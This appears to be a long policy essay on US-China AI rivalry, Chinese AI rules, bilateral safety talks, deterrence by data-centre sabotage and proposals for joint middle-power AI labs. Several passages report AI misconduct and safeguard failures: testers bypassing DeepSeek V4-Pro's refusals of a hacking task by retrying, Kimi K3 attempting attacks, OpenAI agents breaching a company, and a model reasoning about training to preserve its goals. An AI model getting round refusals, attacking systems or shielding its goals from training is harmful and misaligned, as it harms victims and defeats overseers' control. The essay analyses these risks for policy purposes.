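Chinese officials cite American pressure as a reason for self-reliance, much as Americans cite China. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 that China had to master advanced chips and basic software on its own. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. China began trying to make its own chips long before the current restrictions,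 but these have given Chinese companies a stronger reason to join the effort.

American labs probably face less commercial pressure from China's labs than from each other. In November, Google's best model was one index point ahead of Anthropic's and 14 ahead of Moonshot's, so Google would still have a close rival if every Chinese lab closed. China's labs probably have a larger effect on politics, because opponents of a binding American rule can argue that it would not bind the strongest foreign labs.

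### Chinese rules and promises

Chinese law has regulated public AI services for longer than the EU's AI Act has. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies must assess the security of many chatbots and register them with the authorities before offering them to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should show that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

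Most of the risks in that standard concern content, including criticism of the political system, so a company can pass without showing that its model is bad at hacking or easy to control. The 2023 measures are also a poor check on a lab that uses a dangerous model only internally, because they exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public.

Chinese policy has since moved closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers. In the same April 2025 speech, Xi called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. That September, a government-backed framework listed loss of human control among the dangers. The framework is guidance, not law, but it means Chinese officials can discuss the problem without having to adopt a foreign idea.

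The companies' promises are weaker. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but didn't publish a framework for severe risks by the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised through an industry body to set up safety teams and test their models for weaknesses. Unlike the Seoul text, their pledge doesn't commit them to stop developing a model if they can't keep its risks below a set limit.

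Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025. With the consultancy Concordia AI, it published a framework that sets warning levels and red lines for hacking, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. When it tested recent Chinese and American models, some reached the warning levels but none crossed a red line. The framework is closer to what Anthropic and Google publish, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

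### Talks from 2023 to Shenzhen

The US and China agreed to hold talks on AI when Biden met Xi in November 2023, but didn't say what form the talks would take (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Contact resumed in Beijing in May 2026, under Trump. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports a plan for shared practices to keep terrorists and criminals from exploiting the strongest models. Bessent said China was interested because the United States was ahead. Afterwards, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Beijing announced a dialogue on AI, while Washington at first issued no similar statement.

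During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the Chinese and U.S. governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the governments would also set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both parts, with the next round due in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. For example, OpenAI's agents breached an American company in July, and it isn't clear whether the United States would have to tell China about a similar incident.

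Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never start a major military operation without a human involved. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention that agreement but quotes Xi's wider appeal for coordination to keep AI under human control. On the same trip, Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

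So far the talks have produced contact and some shared principles, but no limit on how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Bessent also said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

Rendall and colleagues think cooperation on safety research could succeed even if other agreements fail, because no country wants its rival to lose control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A method for keeping AI under control may be harder to share, since it could also make a rival's models more useful.

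### Checking a model that nobody can recall

Open release has let outsiders study Chinese models without waiting for a treaty. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in the month it came out. Anyone else with enough hardware could have done the same.

Published weights also allow closer study of a model. AISI says some safety research, including part of its own, needs them. Researchers might look for signs that a model reasons about how its actions during training will shape future models. A model that did this might be trying to protect goals it believed its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could help it preserve bad goals.

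Because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is open-weight, researchers in any country can do such work on the same model and read all the reasoning it writes. Customers of the leading American labs usually see only a summary of the reasoning. Outsiders still can't see Z.ai's full training process or its unreleased models, though.

If researchers find a serious fault, Z.ai can correct it in the next version but can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, took Fable offline within hours in June. AISI notes that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses the ability to withdraw it, monitor its users or block them. Refusals are a weak substitute for these controls. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI usually got past the refusal by trying again a few times. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude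 Opus 4.5, which got further.

Testing a model before its weights are published would leave more options for responding to the results. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. On the 23rd, the British and American institutes reported that K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot could still have delayed publishing the weights, but neither government could have ordered it to.

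### Threatening each other's data centres

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the United States and China could restrain each other without a treaty. If either seemed close to an AI that would give it lasting dominance, the other could sabotage the project. The rival might begin by spying, then quietly damage the training run, attack the data centre's software or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Each government would hold back from seeking that dominance because it expected the other to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

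The threat works only if each country can see when its rival is getting close, and can do damage that the rival can't quickly repair. Both conditions are doubtful. An advance in training methods doesn't show up in satellite images, and a lab can copy a model's weights to another site. Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it.

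Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over computing that looked harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. The threat of bombing would be most believable at that point, but leaders would also have the least time to check what was happening.

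In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks were part of a wider war, not an attempt to stop a training run, but they showed that a country hosting foreign compute can become a target.

A third or fourth rival state would make deterrence by sabotage harder to manage. Suppose each rival has a 30% chance of attacking a project that gets too close to dominance, and a 2% chance each year of attacking a harmless one by mistake. If the rivals decide independently, the risks grow as follows:

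| Rival states with frontier projects | Chance that someone attacks a project near dominance | Yearly chance of at least one mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 4% |
| 3 | 51% | 11% |
| 4 | 66% | 22% |

Extra rivals make it more likely that someone stops a dangerous project, but the number of mistakes grows even faster, because every state watches every other. Each state might also wait for another to take the risk of attacking, which would weaken the deterrent without removing the danger of a mistake.

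It would also be harder to know whom to blame. If an attack disabled an American data centre today, China would be an obvious suspect. With four rival states there would be three suspects, besides criminals and escaped AI agents. Even proof that the attacker had used a Chinese model would be weak evidence against China, since anyone can download one. An incident channel could help a government explain an accident before the victim retaliated, but a channel between Washington and Beijing wouldn't include the other two governments.

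### Labs in allied countries

France, Japan and South Korea have no reason to threaten American data centres, so there is little danger of sabotage between allies, but the danger remains between those countries and China. Beijing might count a strong French or Japanese lab as part of the American side, and feel further behind than it did when all its main competitors were in one country.

An allied lab would probably also give American opponents of regulation a weaker argument. A senator can say that a safety law would let China take the lead, but the same claim about France would persuade few people. Yet governments can use a foreign competitor as a reason to avoid limits even when they don't see it as an enemy. In September, European ministers and companies rejected a slowdown because they wanted to catch up with the Americans.

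Secrecy should be easier to reduce among allies, which share intelligence and already test models together. But much of what outsiders know about Chinese models comes from labs publishing their weights, and labs that are behind have more to gain from publishing. Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its strongest models private. If a French or South Korean lab reached the frontier and kept its weights private, outsiders could know less about its best model than they now know about GLM-5.3, unless its government had agreed beforehand to let foreign institutes test it.

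## Joint labs, and what countries can do without one

If France, Japan and South Korea each built a frontier lab, the leading labs would have three more rivals. If the three governments instead paid for one lab together, they would still add one rival unless existing labs closed or merged into it. They could also do without a lab and use their testers, diplomats and suppliers to influence labs elsewhere.

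### Leicht's $500 billion lab

Days after the Fable cut-off in June, Leicht set out what middle powers would have to do to reach the frontier. In his view, no country could pay for the project or withstand American pressure alone. He sees the EU, Canada and Australia as the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he doubts they would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without a full vote.

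The lab would work like a private company, with about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff, most of them from American labs. It would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but not keep those companies' structures. A senior politician from each member country, whom Leicht calls a "project czar", would handle relations with that country's government.

| Item | Cost over four years |
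|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to households, industries and host regions to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Supercomputers and rented compute until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and power grids | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

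These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his chip and data-centre figures could be far off. At $125 billion a year, the lab would cost its three most likely founders about half a percent of their combined economic output. They could afford that, but the annual cost is about 36 times what South Korea has earmarked for its frontier programme next year.

Leicht expects the lab to produce its first model within months of the first data centres opening, and expects that model to be a few months behind the frontier. A frontier model might follow about two years after the launch. He thinks governments would then need to subsidise the lab so it could keep up, and perhaps steer their own industries towards its models.

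Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, and he still prefers access deals with American developers. His essay can serve as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan is hopeless. He also rejects a cheaper version, because a lab that fell short would be one more fast follower.

The essay has very little about safety. It calls for the lab to respond to governments' interest in the subject, and it models the czars' teams on the British taskforce that became a safety institute. But it includes no testing before release, no outside audit and no way for a member to stop a training run. The czars would also have to warn governments that came too close to slowing the lab down.

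Public ownership could still make the lab more careful than its American rivals, because the treasuries funding it could attach conditions and it wouldn't need to win over consumers at first. But Leicht expects some members to try to leave before the lab has a frontier model, which would give its managers a strong reason to hurry.

### Replacing rivals or adding one

People often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded near Geneva in 1954. According to GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the AI researcher Gary Marcus first proposed the idea publicly in 2017. The label now covers very different plans, from testing other people's models to building frontier models. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the Simon Institute's count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that use the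 label.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, proposes an institute for trustworthy AI that would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would join European countries as founders. The institute would begin with research into making AI reliable and understandable, but its design would let it work on the most advanced systems later, in competition with the existing labs.

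A joint project can replace its rivals only if someone has power over them. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage compares today's AI developers to people who each put up a building alone because the law or mistrust keeps them from teaming up. He would like the developers to pool their work. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) would move all frontier training to one facility and let only countries that made verifiable promises about safe computing build up large stocks of chips.

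The United States could also stop private labs from competing with an AI project of its own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industrial supplies, to take so much compute that private labs could no longer train frontier models. The paper notes that experts dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

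The most concrete plan for replacing rivals with a joint project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the project and hire an existing lab, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to do the work. Under the treaty, anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

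| Plan | Main members | Effect on other frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht | EU, Canada, Australia | Adds a rival |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Adds a rival if it reaches the frontier |
| Future of Life Institute | Countries that accept monitoring | Moves their frontier training to one facility |
| Forethought | United States and eight allies | Bans frontier training outside the project in member countries |

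In Gan's model, adding a fourth equal lab slightly raises the risk of catastrophe, while a common rule that slows every lab removes most of that risk. A project that had replaced every rival could choose the slower pace on its own.

Forethought's project would probably not replace every rival. China could join later but would not be a founder, and if it stayed out, the Western project would still be racing Chinese labs. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would attempt alone, so that the project has a long enough lead to pause at dangerous moments. It accepts that this would bring powerful AI sooner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the project would actually pause.

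Forethought's model for a joint AI project is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States held about 61% of it when it began in 1964, and other countries joined because they wanted the service. But some members soon wanted more independence. In the early 1970s, France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. The United States would launch them only for experimental use, which protected Intelsat from competition. This restriction helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. A joint AI project under American control could similarly drive its members to build a rival.

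Forethought also suggests that American allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" if Washington refused to share control. Leicht's lab might then be useful in bargaining even if nobody wanted to finish it. But Forethought imagines the allies threatening to cut corners and race faster, and a lab that made this threat believable would be dangerous if the talks failed.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* concludes that no realistic version of the project would improve safety. Merging the leading labs during a pause could help, but their chief executives would resist it. Europe could more easily create a new lab, but the essay expects it to be two or three generations behind the frontier. This is a good objection to presenting a European catch-up lab as a safety project. It is weaker against the research part of the Centre for Future Generations' plan, which could produce better ways to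 test and understand AI without reaching the frontier. The essay assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement more than it lacks research, and someone who disagrees would see more value in a research institute.

### Rules that would make a joint lab cautious

A joint lab's mandate would determine what its managers did when speed and safety conflicted. The Centre for Future Generations wants its proposed institute to make AI trustworthy, but also to improve Europe's economy and security from the first day. Managers could cite one of these goals to argue for almost any release. A stricter charter could forbid the lab from training a model more capable than the best one already in use elsewhere. In some models of an AI race, a public lab that commits to caution can slow its rivals, and a commitment written into a treaty would be harder to change than a minister's promise.

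The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the institute restrict access to its models more tightly as they become more dangerous. The institute would start by publishing its models' weights, then license them only to approved firms once publication became too risky. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own machines and let customers use them only as a service. The restrictions would match what each model can do only if someone recognised the danger before the weights were published.

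The institute would have two independent expert boards, but both would report to a board of its member governments, which would also have paid for the models. An outside audit would be more convincing if the lab had to give a non-member country's safety institute early access to its models and let that institute publish its conclusions.

Members could also have the right to halt work. Suppose six countries share a lab and each sends its own testers. Each team has a 60% chance of objecting to a dangerous training run and a 5% chance of objecting to a safe one.

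| Objections needed to halt | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| One country | More than 99% | 26% |
| Two countries | 96% | 3% |
| Four countries | 54% | Less than 0.1% |

If any one country could halt the work, the lab would stop by mistake so often that members might abolish the rule. If a halt needed a majority, nearly half of the dangerous runs would continue. Requiring two objections works much better in this example, and would also make it harder for one country to stop the lab over an unrelated trade dispute. The figures depend on testers making independent mistakes, so teams that all used the same methods would catch fewer dangers.

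In Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could win most decisions alone. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block a deployment, as could any four other founders. Starting a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, but the project would have to follow a safety policy approved by a two-thirds vote.

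Forethought would also give leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no single government could take the model for itself. These measures would mainly protect the other members against an American takeover, but members could also use them after an accident.

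Leicht's lab would especially need a right to halt. He wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irreversibly, so that leaving means losing their investment. That would discourage a member from accepting a better offer elsewhere. But a country that thought the lab was becoming dangerous couldn't withdraw its money in protest either.

### Verification and talks

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* programme (2026), run with Macroscopic Ventures, is based on the view that the United States or China will almost certainly build the first AI that can take over AI research. It offers about $10 million for work on how other countries can still make this safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Bengio and Leicht are among its advisers. The programme suggests that middle powers could evaluate models independently and act as neutral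 verifiers of an agreement between the superpowers. Applications closed on 23 October, so it is too early to judge results.

Countries without nuclear weapons did similar work during the Cold War. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how a worldwide network of seismic stations could detect underground nuclear tests. Sweden had given up its own weapons programme but still had the experts. The group spent two decades designing and testing the network, and its work became the basis for monitoring the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The stations have since detected all of North Korea's announced tests. But Sweden couldn't make the nuclear powers accept the treaty, which still isn't in force, partly because the United States and China signed it without ratifying it.

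Middle powers could develop ways to check training runs before the United States and China are ready to agree on a limit. They could also run some of the checks, such as tracking where chips are.

Both sides would have to consider the verifier neutral enough. Franklin (2026) thinks the rift between the United States and Europe has made this easier, because China used to see countries such as Britain as part of the American camp. But US allies are also moving closer to Washington in some ways. Brookings reports that the US-led supply-chain pact Pax Silica has 24 signatories and the EU joined in late June after initial French opposition. Beijing might not accept inspectors from a bloc that has just joined an American pact.

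Hosting talks requires less trust. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Singapore later brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. But a host can't control what follows. At a follow-up summit in Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

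Franklin also recommends that middle powers use their markets to require incident reports, and suggests building ways for rivals to respond together to accidents. If China accepted some basic limits, Franklin argues, Americans who want stronger safety rules could say that caution needn't put their country at a disadvantage. That is an optimistic view of how Washington would react, but the same steps would be useful with a later administration.

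Governments could also prepare agreements for a time when politicians are more willing to sign them. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaty texts in advance, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that countries could adopt them quickly in a crisis. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* instead recommends agreeing on red lines now and then creating a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency and a treaty, along with national regulation and an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. It acknowledges that building all of this could take decades. Drafting a treaty text is much quicker and would help with either of these last two plans.

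### Britain's search for leverage

Several of the latest proposals concern Britain. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in April that Britain would work on AI security with other middle powers, such as France, Germany and Canada, and that this shouldn't weaken its relationship with the United States. Three months later, after the Fable cut-off, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) warned that a strategy based only on closeness to Washington looked less and less sensible. In October the think tank's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that Britain should help other middle powers cooperate. By December the think tank saw Britain's G20 presidency as a chance to seek global limits, though *How the UK should push for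 safer AI* (2026) cautions that these would need American and Chinese support.

Much of the British debate is about access. The government is setting up an AI taskforce modelled on the one that bought vaccines during the pandemic. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that the taskforce should make Britain useful enough that Washington and the labs would both lose by cutting it off. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that publicly backed British firms such as Fractile and OLIX, which work on AI infrastructure, could give Britain something to offer the United States.

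Better access could help British hospitals without making any lab safer. It might even make ministers quieter about a lab's failures, for fear of losing the deal. Bargaining would help safety only if governments asked for something labs wouldn't otherwise do, such as giving testers early access to models they use only internally.

The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe will struggle to shape AI if it remains outside the industry. The events of June support this, since Britain's testing expertise didn't get it an exemption. But the Netherlands, through ASML, has a capability that others need, even though it has no frontier lab.

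Leicht also proposes that European manufacturers form joint ventures with American labs. The manufacturers would contribute data and knowledge of their factories, and the labs would contribute models. Leicht expects each side to need the other too much to exploit it. Caffarra (2026) criticizes this proposal in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* and thinks the search for leverage will leave Europe more dependent.

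Caffarra, a competition economist, asks who would control the combined system and keep the profits. Once a factory has built its production around one lab's model, switching to another is expensive. If switching to an equally good model would cost €6 million, the lab could raise its price by nearly that much before the factory left. Losing the factory would hurt the lab less, because it would still have all its other customers. Caffarra says this has already happened to Europe with American cloud services.

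Leicht's essay on the joint lab partly supports Caffarra. He writes that economic interdependence doesn't truly bind the current American administration, so a joint venture might not have prevented the June order. Dependence could also weaken safety enforcement, because the Commission would find it harder to withdraw a model from the market if European factories couldn't run without it.

Caffarra wants Europe to build its own "stack" and doubts that frontier models are as essential as Leicht assumes. Europe could start with data centres and cloud services, which would give its governments more machines to inspect without adding a frontier lab. But it would still need American chips, and if the best models turned out to be essential, European companies would have to choose between depending on foreign models and using weaker software.

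### When Washington offers one member a better deal

The United States could break up a coalition by offering one member better terms than the coalition can. Leicht's example is Britain, which might get large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. A podcast by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, compares middle-power cooperation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

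Suppose a joint lab is worth 10 to each member if everyone stays and nothing if anyone leaves, while a member that leaves for an American side deal gets 4. A member should stay if it sees at least a 40% chance that all the others will. With three members, each of the other two must be at least 63% likely to stay, and with six members, the figure for each of the other five is 83%. If Washington doubles its offer to 8, the figure for six members rises to 96%.

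A penalty for leaving would help. If a member lost 3 by accepting the original offer, the offer would be worth only 1, and in a group of six each of the others would need to be only 63% likely to stay. This is the reasoning behind Leicht's plan to make members commit their resources in advance. A coalition would also be safer if it could survive the loss of any one member, which is a reason to begin with a small, committed group and add others later.

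Airbus, Leicht's model for public ownership, lost one of its founding governments within two years. Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop a European airliner with Rolls-Royce engines. The next year Rolls-Royce won a large contract to supply engines for Lockheed's TriStar, an American airliner, and gave that work priority. Britain withdrew from Airbus in 1969, partly because it doubted the plane would sell. The project survived because West Germany increased its share to half, a British company kept making the wings, and the American company General Electric supplied the engines. Britain rejoined in 1979.

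A joint AI lab might not recover so easily. Airbus could buy American engines because the US government let General Electric sell them to a competitor of Boeing. Washington might not let Nvidia sell chips to Leicht's lab. A group of countries that shared testing methods or monitoring equipment could more easily carry on if one member left. Washington would also have less reason to lure members away, because the group wouldn't be building a rival to American labs.
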